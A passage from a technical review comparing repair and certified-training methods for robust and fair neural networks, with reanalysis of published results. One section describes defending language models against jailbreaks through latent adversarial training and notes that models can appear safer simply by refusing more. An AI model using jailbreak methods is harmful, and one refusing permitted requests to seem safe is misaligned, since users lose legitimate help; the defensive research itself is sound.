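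They also repaired the network separately for four age groups. In the caption of their results table, they report an accuracy loss of less than 0.9%, but accuracy for ages 25 to 54 fell 7.3 points, from 76.6% to 69.3%. After this repair, the network was no more accurate than approving everyone. They also report improvements of up to 99.3% in the caption, but only this age group improved that much.

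Oddly, the repair for ages 25 to 54 reduced accuracy much more than the repair for all ages. An exact repair for all ages must meet every requirement of the narrower one, so it cannot need a smaller change to the weights. The likely reason is that each repair used only 30 sampled areas, and the sample for ages 25 to 54 may have included more areas that were hard to repair.

### Traffic signs under tiny disturbances

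The second experiment used a convolutional network for GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic-sign photographs. Each pixel could change by up to 1/255, and the tolerance was 0.5. Fu and colleagues report results for classes 0, 20 and 40, each with its own region X, a box of mid-range pixel values. REGLO again repaired 30 random areas for each class. Where the figures differ between classes, the table gives them in that order.

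| Method | Proved bound | Largest difference PGD found | Violations | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 232 / 240 / 246 | 5.6 / 8.3 / 6.4 | 100% | 98.1% |
| Standard, then fine-tuning | 230 / 236 / 241 | 3.8 / 5.2 / 4.5 | 100% | 96.5 / 95.8 / 97.0% |
| Standard, then REGLO | 7.6 / 2.3 / 4.1 | 0.2 / 0.08 / 0.1 | 0.0% | 97.4 / 90.9 / 96.0% |
| Adversarial training | 59 / 54 / 64 | 0.7 / 0.4 / 0.7 | 94.4 / 37.4 / 99.9% | 91.5% |
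| Adversarial, then fine-tuning | 59 / 50 / 61 | 0.4 / 0.3 / 0.5 | 18.7 / 0.3 / 36.8% | 85.9 / 86.7 / 86.3% |
| Adversarial, then REGLO | 9.2 / 4.5 / 5.8 | 0.08 / 0.06 / 0.09 | 0.0% | 86.5 / 79.9 / 79.5% |

For classes 0 and 40, REGLO produced much lower bounds than adversarial training and lost far less accuracy. For class 20, the two methods were about equally accurate. PGD found no difference above the tolerance in the repaired networks, but the proved bounds are 5 to 15 times the tolerance, so violations may remain. Outside these two experiments, Fu and colleagues report that repaired networks satisfied their properties on three security datasets.

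The two PGD measures are inconsistent here too. For the adversarially trained network and class 20, the largest difference is 0.4, which is within the tolerance, yet 37.4% of the pairs reportedly exceed it. Perhaps the measures come from different samples, or the "largest" difference is an average. Neither explanation resolves the problem with the repaired credit network, because an average of 0.028 still requires at least one pair that differs by at least that much.

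Adversarial training took 46 minutes. Standard training took under 3 minutes, and each repair took another 15 or 16. But each repair covers the region of only one class. Fu and colleagues trained on 42 classes, and separate repairs for all of them would take about 11 hours. A network with all 42 repairs would also have to meet many more constraints and would probably lose more accuracy than these results show.

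Combining adversarial training with repair usually worked poorly. Fu and colleagues state that the combination improves robustness more but reduces accuracy. PGD found smaller differences in these networks, but in seven of the eight regions across both experiments, the proved bound was higher than after repairing the standard network. On traffic signs, the combination also lost 5 to 12 more points of accuracy than adversarial training alone.

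### How much of the improvement is a change of scale

The proved bound and the PGD measures depend on the scale of the network's raw scores, which has no effect on decisions. Dividing the last-layer weights and output biases of the standard credit network by 1,300 would lower the proved bound from 12.5 to just below 0.01. The network would then provably meet the target for all ages and keep its original accuracy of 76.6%. Dividing by 500 would do the same for the three traffic-sign regions, at 98.1% accuracy.

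This trivial change beats every method in both tables on robustness without losing accuracy, so the measures cannot show whether a repair made decisions fairer or more stable.

The results also suggest that REGLO achieved part of its improvement in this way. The next table shows the factor by which REGLO reduced each of the two measures when it repaired the standard network.

| Region | Proved bound | Largest difference PGD found | Accuracy lost (points) |
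|---|---|---|---|
| Credit, up to 24 | 14 times | 17 times | 0.3 |
| Credit, 65 and over | 34 times | 33 times | 0.9 |
| Credit, 55 to 64 | 35 times | 37 times | 0.9 |
| Credit, all ages | 43 times | 47 times | 1.0 |
| Credit, 25 to 54 | 166 times | 128 times | 7.3 |
| Traffic signs, class 0 | 31 times | 28 times | 0.7 |
| Traffic signs, class 40 | 60 times | 64 times | 2.1 |
| Traffic signs, class 20 | 104 times | 104 times | 7.2 |

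In most rows, repair lowered the proved bound and the largest difference PGD found by almost the same factor, as it would if it had shrunk all the last-layer weights by the same proportion. Adversarial training lowered the two by different factors. For credit applicants of all ages, the proved bound fell by a factor of 2.7 and the largest difference PGD found fell by a factor of 9.7.

Shrinking could also explain the loss of accuracy. REGLO changes the last-layer weights but not the output biases, so if the weights become very small, the outputs depend more on the biases. In the extreme case, the network gives everyone the same answer, and the 69.3% accuracy for ages 25 to 54 is consistent with that. But a conflict between robustness and accuracy would also make stronger repairs reduce accuracy more, so the pattern does not prove that shrinking is the cause.

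Counting the decisions that change when age changes, before and after repair, would answer the question, because the count does not depend on the scale of the scores. Ma and colleagues measured ProF this way.

### What adversarial training costs in accuracy

Adversarial training reduced accuracy on traffic signs by 6.6 points, which is normal for image classifiers. Such losses occur partly because some details help to identify an object but are easy to disturb, so a robust network has to rely on them less. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 models from RobustBench with ordinary models to measure the loss. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and ImageNet contains larger ones in 1,000 classes. The last column uses only the models for which Bunzel found the accuracy of an ordinary model with exactly the same architecture.

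| Dataset and permitted change | Models | Average accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Loss from adversarial training (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, total length 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per pixel | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 |

The true loss of accuracy on ImageNet is probably larger, because the ordinary models in this comparison used an older training recipe that has since been improved. Bunzel argues that papers on robust models should always report this loss, because a company deciding whether to use such a model needs to know whether it lowers accuracy by two points or ten.

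These losses do not show that repair is better for such images, because repair has not been tested on models of this size and the disturbances here are four or eight times as large as those in the traffic-sign experiment.

### Robust image models at larger scale

Progress on CIFAR-10 has been slow. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023) describes a rise in accuracy under attack from 44% to 71% in about six years. The top model in RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ranking, published in 2024, reached 73.71% under attack and 93.68% on ordinary images. Its training used 300 million synthetic images. *VanillaBench* still lists another model as the most robust, at 75.28%, although a later attack reduced that score to 73.10%.

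More computing power alone is unlikely to solve this. Debenedetti and colleagues found that extra computing power improves adversarial training less than standard training. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) fitted formulas to 238 training runs and predicted that current methods would need thousands of years on a leading supercomputer to match human robustness on CIFAR-10.

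On ImageNet, a large increase in both data and model size helped much more. Wang and colleagues trained AdvXL, a model with about one billion parameters, on more than a billion captioned web images. It classified 83.9% of ordinary ImageNet images correctly, and 71.0% when an attack could change each pixel by up to 4/255. The best earlier model had reached 78.9% and 59.6%. More data and a larger model can therefore improve both robustness and accuracy, despite the trade-off between them. But ordinary models also benefit from more data, and the best one in Bunzel's comparison reached 91.0% accuracy.

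To reduce the computation this required, AdvXL's training started with small images and a weak attack, then switched briefly to larger images and a stronger attack. In a test on a smaller model, halving the width and height of the images in the first stage cut the computation to about a quarter, while accuracy fell by only 2.5 points on ordinary images and 2.0 under attack. AdvXL still needed about 12 times as much computation as the best earlier model, but it would have needed about 250 times as much without these reductions.

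*Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) applied adversarial training to CLIP, a type of model that learns to match images with captions and can sort images into categories it was never trained to label. The resulting model, ΔCLIP, reached 74.8% accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images and 60.0% under attack. OpenAI's standard CLIP reached 76.6% on ordinary images and 0% under the same attack. Earlier researchers had saved computation by adversarially fine-tuning an already trained CLIP model on ImageNet, but the best of those models reached only 42.5% under attack and often did badly on other datasets.

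Wang, Xie and colleagues say that adversarial training reduces ordinary performance little or not at all. This is roughly true on ImageNet, but on a set of satellite images their adversarially trained model, ΔCLIP, scored 37.8%, compared with 61.4% for OpenAI's model. ΔCLIP is larger and was trained on different data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of adversarial training. Training took about a week on a TPU v4-512 pod, a large cluster of Google's AI chips.

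Fine-tuning with fewer resources still gives weaker results. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) adapted a smaller CLIP model with 100,000 pairs of web images and captions. Across 14 datasets, the model averaged 56.1% accuracy on ordinary images and 33.6% under AutoAttack, even though the attack could change each pixel by at most 1/255.

*Defense That Attacks* (2025) trained 36 image models and found that perturbed images made to fool an adversarially trained model are more likely to fool other models. Publishing such a model could therefore make ordinary models easier to attack.

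### Adversarial training of language models

In language models, the main aim is to resist *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to make a model give harmful answers. A prompt consists of separate words or word pieces, so PGD cannot change it in small steps as it can a pixel. Searching for harmful prompts during training is possible but takes a lot of compute. *Latent adversarial training* instead perturbs the numbers the model computes internally, which can be changed in small steps.

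*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) describes one such method. Let h be the model's internal values for a prompt, y a harmless answer and y′ a harmful one. The attack looks for a perturbation δ that maximises

L(h + δ, y) − L(h + δ, y′),

where L is high when the model is unlikely to give the answer. The perturbation therefore makes the harmless answer less likely and the harmful one more likely. After 16 steps of PGD, training adjusts the weights to reverse this effect. The length of δ must stay below 6.

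A perturbation within that limit may not match any possible prompt, and a real jailbreak may change the internal values by more than 6. Even a proof covering every permitted δ would therefore not show that the model resists every jailbreak.

Researchers judge these models by testing them. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) used six kinds of jailbreak and tried each prompt five times. It measured usefulness by how often another language model preferred the trained model's answers to an older model's. A model can become safer by refusing more often, much as a classifier can become fair by giving everyone the same answer. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (October 2026) therefore also tested for unnecessary refusals, and it reports better resistance to jailbreaks without a loss of usefulness.

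Adversarial training still takes a lot of computation because each PGD step needs a forward and a backward pass through the model. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) tries to reduce this with an attack that needs less computation and a defence that trains few parameters.

### When data, computing power or proof is the constraint

REGLO can repair a network without its training data, whereas ordinary adversarial training needs labelled or captioned examples. REGLO still needs a region X, and Fu and colleagues built the traffic-sign regions from training images. The owner of a credit network could instead use the range of values that the application form allows. ProF needs a small training sample, and its repairs lowered accuracy by an average of 2.3 points in its main tests.

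Adversarial training becomes more attractive when there is plenty of data, especially for large models. The variety of the data also matters. OpenAI's CLIP scored about 70% on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects, while the two versions that researchers had fine-tuned on ImageNet with the stronger attack scored 44% and 40%.

When computing power is limited, the better choice between repair and adversarial training depends on the size of the network. Repair took less computing power for one class of traffic signs, but for the small credit network, adversarial training took half as long as standard training followed by repair. Adversarial training for a model the size of AdvXL takes a lot of computing power but is possible, while the verifiers that REGLO depends on cannot handle a network that large.

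A proof requires running a verifier on the final network, whichever method produced it. The bound of 4.69 for the adversarially trained credit network is as valid as the bound of 0.29 for the repaired one, but much weaker. Proofs for larger image models exist but cover fewer images. *LipShiFT* (2025) lists a network that correctly classifies 48.4% of the images in Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, and has proofs for 37.0%.

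Changing an applicant's age provably moves the repaired credit network's score by at most 0.29. If the network outputs a single score with a decision boundary at zero, age can change the decision only for applicants who score between −0.29 and 0.29. A lender can run the network on past applications and count how many fall in that range. If most do, the proof rules out an age-dependent decision for only a minority of applicants.

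## Training methods that build the guarantee in

Adversarial training alone does not provide a proof, but other methods produce a network together with one. They suit an owner who has the training data and the resources to retrain, and one of them works on a classifier that is already trained. The proofs differ greatly in what they cover, and two of the published guarantees are weaker than their wording suggests.

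### Refusing to answer near a boundary

*Globally-Robust Neural Networks* gives the network an extra output, ⊥, for inputs too close to a decision boundary. Let yᵢ be the score of class i, and let Kᵢ be a proved limit on how fast that score can change with the input. If class j has the highest score and the input may move by up to δ, the score of ⊥ is

y⊥ = max over i ≠ j of yᵢ + (Kᵢ + Kⱼ)·δ.

The score y⊥ is a rival class's score plus the most it could gain on the winner when the input changes by up to δ. The network answers only if the winner's score, yⱼ, is higher than y⊥. Suppose the winner scores 5 and the rival 3, and these scores can change by at most 2 and 1 per unit of change in the input. The rival can then gain at most 3δ on the winner. For δ = 0.5, y⊥ is 4.5, so the network answers. For δ = 1, y⊥ is 6, so the network refuses.

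An answer therefore proves that no change of up to δ can alter the label. It follows that any two inputs at most 2δ apart have the same label if both get an answer, because their midpoint is within δ of each and must share its label with both. This guarantee holds for every pair of inputs, but a network that always refuses to answer also satisfies it.

Adding ⊥ to a finished network requires no training, but the result would be useless. The limits K come from multiplying the largest stretching factor of each layer, and for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network the product exceeds ten million. Training with ⊥ as a class that is never correct penalises steep networks. This training reduced the limit to 15.8, compared with a true value of at least 11.0.

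| Dataset and δ (total length) | Ordinary network | GloRo, ignoring refusals | GloRo, correct and certified | Best earlier method, correct and certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.3 | 99.2% | 99.0% | 95.7% | 94.0% |
| Digits, 1.58 | 99.0% | 97.0% | 62.8% | 47.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | 85.7% | 77.0% | 58.4% | 51.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 36/255 | 35.9% | 35.5% | 22.4% | 20.1% |

On CIFAR-10, the network rejects almost a fifth of all images even though its top prediction for them is correct. Certifying the whole test set takes 0.4 seconds because the bounds need to be calculated only once. An earlier method that calculates separate bounds for each image took 42 minutes.

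Rescaling the scores cannot improve these figures, though it can improve REGLO's measures. Dividing the last-layer weights and biases by ten shrinks the scores and the limits by the same factor, so the network rejects the same inputs.

### Averaging over noise

Yeom and Fredrikson (2020), in *Individual Fairness Revisited*, add random noise t to a person's features and replace the classifier's answer with the probability of each answer under that noise, without changing the classifier's weights. The user chooses a distance D between people, with a weight for each feature, and the noise has a density proportional to exp(−2D(0, t)).

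If two people are at distance D, moving from one to the other changes the density of the noise at any point by a factor of at most c = exp(2D). The probabilities of any outcome for the two people can then differ by at most

(c − 1)/(c + 1) ≤ (ln c)/2 = D.

This is the fairness condition of Dwork and colleagues, and it holds for every pair of people and any classifier. For example, suppose a classifier approves incomes above 0.5 and an income gap of 0.1 counts as a distance of 0.5. After smoothing, an income of 0.5 gives a 50% chance of approval and an income of 0.6 gives 82%. The 32-point difference is within the 50 points that the distance allows.

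The guarantee covers predicted probabilities but not the decisions based on them, so a lender who approves everyone above 50% still gives opposite answers to applicants at 49% and 51%. Strict fairness gives the protected feature a weight of zero, which would require infinitely wide noise in that feature, so the user has to choose a small positive weight instead.

Yeom and Fredrikson make it easier to choose a distance by showing how to derive one from a linear model, with each feature weighted by the size of its coefficient. They smoothed neural networks on four datasets using scaled versions of these distances. With Gaussian noise, the smoothed networks were often about as accurate as the originals. The method needs no training data, but each decision requires running the network many times on noisy inputs, which Fu and colleagues consider unacceptable for many applications.

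### Penalising a proved bound

Training can also use a verifier. CROWN-IBP, introduced in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019), computes bounds on the network's scores over all permitted changes to each training image. The training loss includes the worst case those bounds allow, so lowering that part of the loss improves the provable result. The proof is local because training covers only permitted changes to the training images, and each new image needs its own check. Accuracy also suffers on harder tasks. A CIFAR-10 network trained for changes of up to 2.2/255 per pixel misclassified 26.2% of unchanged images, and for 50.5% of images the verifier could not prove that the network would give the correct label under all such changes.

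Khedr and Shoukry (2022), in *CertiFair*, apply the same idea to fairness over the whole input space. They run a verifier on a twin network to get an upper bound B on the difference between two people's outputs, then minimise

(1 − λ)·(ordinary loss) + λ·B,

where λ sets the importance of fairness. They prove that the network is fair if training brings B to zero. As printed, however, B covers every pair of people in the input domain, including pairs who are not similar. It can be zero only if the network gives everybody the same output, so this theorem never applies to a useful network.

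The guarantee comes from a second, sound and complete verifier, which checks whether the trained network gives similar people different answers. Khedr and Shoukry divide the input space into parts, one for each combination of categorical features such as occupation, and count the parts that contain no counterexample. The next table gives their results for the relaxed form of fairness, in which numerical features may also differ slightly.

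| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary → penalised | Parts proved fair, ordinary → penalised |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 84.6% → 82.3% | 6.4% → 100% |
| German Credit | 75.3% → 73.0% | 8.6% → 95.1% |
| Compas | 68.3% → 65.1% | 47.2% → 100% |
| Law School | 87.6% → 79.9% | 6.9% → 51.9% |

The two scores of 100% are complete proofs of global fairness, which REGLO did not achieve on its credit network. But the accuracy figures don't show how much this guarantee restricts a network. Small permitted changes can form chains, so everyone in the same part must get the same answer, whatever their age or working hours. The fair Adult network can therefore base its decisions only on categorical features. It is still 82.3% accurate, which suggests those features carry most of the useful information in this dataset.

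Khedr and Shoukry also tried a penalty that covers only the neighbourhoods of the training examples. It did worse on German Credit, with 86.4% of the parts proved fair, but better on Law School, with 78.5%.

### Training until no counterexample remains

Training with a penalty may not fully enforce a property, but a training loop can repeat until the verifier finds no violations. *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) introduced such a loop, which Fu and colleagues call VGRP. Its classifier is a collection of logic rules, not a neural network. Each rule adds a number to the score when its conditions hold, and the classifier labels an input malicious if the total is zero or more.

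One of their examples is a classifier that detects websites that secretly mine cryptocurrency. Its two features are whether the site uses WebAssembly, a format for fast code, and how many background processes (web workers) it runs. More web workers should never make a site look less suspicious. The verifier finds a violation, a site that scores higher with one worker than with three. Let R₁ and R₂ be the sums of the rules that apply to the site with one worker and with three, respectively. The loop adds the constraint R₁ ≤ R₂, trains for one epoch under it and runs the verifier again, which then finds no violation.

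When the loop ends, the property holds for all possible inputs. Chen and colleagues support several properties, including *stability*, which limits how much the score can change when chosen features take any value. This is individual fairness with a tolerance, although they use it to stop spammers from evading detection by changing features that are easy to fake. They enforced five properties at once on a detector of Twitter spam accounts. Its detection rate was 5.4 percentage points lower than an ordinary classifier's, and its false positive rate was 0.1 points higher.

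### Starting fair and trying to stay fair

Zhang and Sun (2025), in *Correct-By-Construction*, try to avoid verifying trained networks because it is so slow. For one network trained on the Adult dataset, a verifier checked only 21 of 16,000 parts of the input space in three hours and found 15 of them unfair. Networks with random weights close to zero are much easier to verify, and the same verifier proved one fair in 38 minutes. That network was 75.4% accurate, roughly what it would score by predicting a low income for everyone.

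Training then has to preserve this fairness. For each example, the algorithm keeps the true value of the sensitive feature with probability

e^γ/(e^γ + k − 1),

where k is the number of possible values, and otherwise substitutes another value at random. The setting γ should make the expected effect of the sensitive feature on certain weights zero. Zhang and Sun conclude that the trained network is guaranteed to be fair for every input.

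This does not follow, because their main theorem shows only that the network is *expected* to be fair after one update, and its proof ignores the higher-order effects of a weight change. Suppose the score includes a term w·s, where s is −1 or 1 and w starts at zero. Random values of s make the average update to w zero, but the values in one batch of 64 examples rarely cancel exactly, so w is probably not zero after the first update. If income varies continuously, someone is then close enough to the boundary for s to change the answer. Larger batches make w smaller, but not zero.

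In nine combinations of dataset and sensitive feature, changing the sensitive feature did not change the network's prediction for anyone in the test data. With ordinary training, it changed the prediction for 74% of the people in the Law School data. Average accuracy fell from 80.8% to 80.2%, and training on Adult took 2% longer. This is strong evidence that the method reduces unfairness, but claiming global fairness would require checking the final network with a verifier.

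### Clipping hidden features between two bounds

SMiLE gets around the slow verification in a different way. Francobaldi, Lombardi and Lodi (2026), in *SMiLE*, design the network so that the proof can ignore its complicated part. A *backbone* h, which can be any network, computes a list of hidden features. Two much simpler models, l and u, compute a lower and an upper bound for each feature from the same input. The network clips the features to these bounds,

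clip(h(x)) = max(l(x), min(u(x), h(x))),

and a linear output layer g turns the result into a score. Whatever the backbone computes, the clipped features lie in the box between l(x) and u(x). If no two points in the boxes of two similar inputs give scores more than ε apart, the network is globally robust.

In the small credit network, the score is at least the income u, so it can be clipped to between u and u + 0.5. Neither bound depends on the protected feature s, so people with the same income always score within 0.5 of each other. The score of applicant (1, 1) falls from 3 to 1.5, as in the exact last-layer repair. Applicant (0.2, 1) keeps the original score of 0.6 because it is already within the bounds. The last-layer repair lowered that score to 0.3 because its new weight changes the score of everyone for whom the unit is active.

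Francobaldi and colleagues train all the parts together, in three phases:

1. *Pretraining* makes the score accurate whether it comes from the backbone or from either bound. It also penalises bounds that cross, since clipping would then block most of the gradient and training would fail.
2. *Training* looks for a pair of inputs, with a point in each one's box, that violates the property. The size of the violation becomes a penalty in the loss, and the penalty's weight grows for as long as the violation lasts. When the network no longer violates the property on this pair, the search finds a new one.
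3. *Post-training* repeats the search and changes l, u and g just enough to correct each violation. It ends when the solver proves that none is left.

The search is a mixed-integer program over l, u and g alone, so a larger backbone does not slow it down. It starts with a short time limit and doubles it until the search finds a violation or proves there is none. If the search reaches the maximum time first, it still returns a proven upper bound on the largest remaining violation.

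The third phase repairs the network without training data and keeps the new weights close to the old ones. Unlike REGLO, it changes more than the last layer. The extended version, *SMiLE* (2025), explains why this is necessary. An earlier SMiLE, designed for requirements on single inputs, corrected violations by changing only g. For pairs of inputs, the worst violations had their hidden features at opposite corners of large boxes, and changing g could bring the two outputs within the tolerance only by making the output almost constant. Loose difference bounds can also make the output almost constant in REGLO.

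### A global proof compared with local ones

Francobaldi and colleagues tested SMiLE against CROWN-IBP on the simple task of deciding whether a handwritten digit is a zero. Each pixel could change by up to δ, and SMiLE had to keep the change in the score within a tolerance between 0.75 and 1.25. All 15 SMiLE networks ended with a complete proof. The table covers the first 1,000 test images and averages SMiLE's results over three tolerances. "Proved" means the answer is correct and no permitted change can alter it.

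| δ | Ordinary network under PGD | CROWN-IBP, unperturbed images | CROWN-IBP, proved | SMiLE, unperturbed images | SMiLE, proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.50% | 100.00% | 99.90% | 98.80% | 97.57% |
| 0.05 | 90.40% | 99.70% | 99.20% | 97.87% | 94.33% |
| 0.075 | 75.70% | 99.60% | 99.20% | 97.07% | 92.37% |
| 0.1 | 66.80% | 99.60% | 99.00% | 95.87% | 90.57% |

At δ = 0.1, SMiLE's proved accuracy is no better than that of a network that always answers "not zero". Such a network would be right, and provably robust, about 90% of the time, because about nine in ten digits are not zeros.

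The structure of the proof explains much of this loss. The search may pick different points in the box even for two identical images, so a proof requires that no movement within one image's box shifts the score by more than ε. The box always contains its lower bound l(x), and in these networks both l(x) and g(l(x)) are linear functions of the pixels. The network's score therefore always stays within ε of a linear classifier's score. SMiLE certifies an answer only when the network's score is beyond ±ε, where the linear classifier must give the same answer. The convolutional backbone can therefore affect which images get a certificate, but not which answer is certified. More complex bounds would relax this limit but slow down the search.

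SMiLE's advantage is speed. Training took 2.1 hours on average, compared with 3.9 for CROWN-IBP. Classifying and certifying the test images took 0.03 seconds, because SMiLE only compares each score with ε, while CROWN-IBP needed 11.2 seconds to compute bounds for each image. Either method can certify an unfamiliar image, and either may fail to do so. The difference between global and local guarantees therefore matters less for keeping labels stable than it does when the score itself is used, since only SMiLE limits how far the score can move for every possible input.

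To test fairness, Francobaldi and colleagues trained networks to predict reoffending, law school admission and local crime rates, with race as the protected feature. Every trained network again had a proof of fairness for the whole input space. Accuracy was about the same as with ordinary training and higher than with CertiFair. When they changed the recorded race of people in the test data, the largest change in output was much smaller than for ordinary networks and generally no larger than for networks trained with CertiFair.

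Some of the tolerances were very generous, however. For law school admission, they ranged from 1 to 5 on the raw score. A change from −2.5 to 2.5 raises the predicted probability of admission from 8% to 92%, so race can still decide the outcome for many applicants under a model proven fair at a tolerance of 5. At a tolerance of 1, the largest possible change is from 38% to 62%.

### How REGLO compares with VGRP and CertiFair

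Fu and colleagues compared REGLO with VGRP on three security datasets with 7 to 25 features. The property limited how much the score could change when the features changed slightly.

| Dataset and method | Malicious cases caught | Legitimate cases flagged | Accuracy | Property satisfied? | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptojacking, REGLO | 98.51% | 2.19% | 98.19% | Yes | 3.1 seconds |
| Cryptojacking, VGRP | 98.40% | 2.20% | 98.10% | Yes | 139 minutes |
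| Twitter spam accounts, REGLO | 94.64% | 9.19% | 93.08% | Yes | 3.5 minutes |
| Twitter spam accounts, VGRP | 87.1% | 2.3% | 92.20% | No | over 24 hours |
| Twitter spam URLs, REGLO | 98.95% | 1.4% | 98.60% | Yes | 8.7 minutes |
| Twitter spam URLs, VGRP | 99.40% | 5.80% | 96.50% | Yes | 130 minutes |

REGLO was far faster on all three. Fu and colleagues also report that VGRP reduces accuracy by up to 7.54%, but this figure matches the difference in the share of spam accounts caught (94.64% against 87.1%). The largest difference in accuracy is 2.1 points, on spam URLs.

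REGLO's network is arguably worse than VGRP's at detecting spam accounts, because it flags four times as many legitimate users. If 100 of 10,000 accounts were spam, REGLO's network would catch about 95 of them and flag 910 legitimate accounts, while VGRP's would catch 87 and flag 228. VGRP ran out of time before satisfying the property, so its figures come from an unfinished classifier. In their own tests, though, Chen and colleagues completed their training on this dataset.

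The tolerances were also wide, at 5 for spam accounts and 10 for URLs. If the scores are logits, a change of 10 can raise the probability of "malicious" from under 1% to over 99%. So REGLO's success on these two datasets is weaker evidence than a "yes" in the table suggests.

The comparison with CertiFair on German Credit contains a more serious error. Fu and colleagues state that random sampling of pairs found counterexamples in 4.94% and 13.59% of cases for CertiFair's two kinds of network. These figures are 100% minus CertiFair's published results of 95.06% and 86.41%. They measure the share of the input space's parts that were not proved fair, not the share of sampled pairs, and a single bad pair is enough for a part to fail. The two labels also appear to be swapped, since the lower figure belongs to the global penalty. In addition, CertiFair's results are for the relaxed form of fairness,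 while REGLO's repair let only age change.

These numbers therefore can't be compared with REGLO's 0.0% of violating pairs to determine which network is fairer. The accuracy comparison is sounder. REGLO's repair lowered accuracy by one point, while Khedr and Shoukry report losses of 2.3 points with the global penalty and 5.3 with the local one.

### When to train and when to repair

An owner who has the training data and can change the architecture has good reason to use one of these training methods instead of repair. SMiLE proved its property over the whole input space in every reported test, while REGLO's repairs of the credit and traffic-sign networks did not yield a proof. SMiLE best suits tasks where a simple model already does fairly well, as with many tables of personal data, because its certified answers can be no better than its simple bounds. For harder image tasks, CROWN-IBP or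 GloRo probably gives more useful certificates. GloRo takes less compute to run and suits uses where a person can handle the cases it refuses.

Without the data, the options are REGLO and smoothing. Smoothing has the stronger proof, since it covers every pair and needs no verifier, and it works even if the owner can only query the network. But it gives probabilities instead of fixed decisions and takes longer to produce each output, while REGLO doesn't change the network's running time. If a small sample of data is available and only certain people's neighbourhoods matter, ProF is the better repair.

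For strict individual fairness, training methods, like repair methods, have to do better than the crude baseline of giving the network the same age or race for everyone.

Clipping could also repair a network that has already been trained, if someone fitted suitable bounds around its hidden features. Most scores would stay the same, and the proof would not depend on the network's size. Francobaldi and colleagues trained the backbone together with its bounds, so their results do not show how much accuracy a network would lose if the bounds were added after training.
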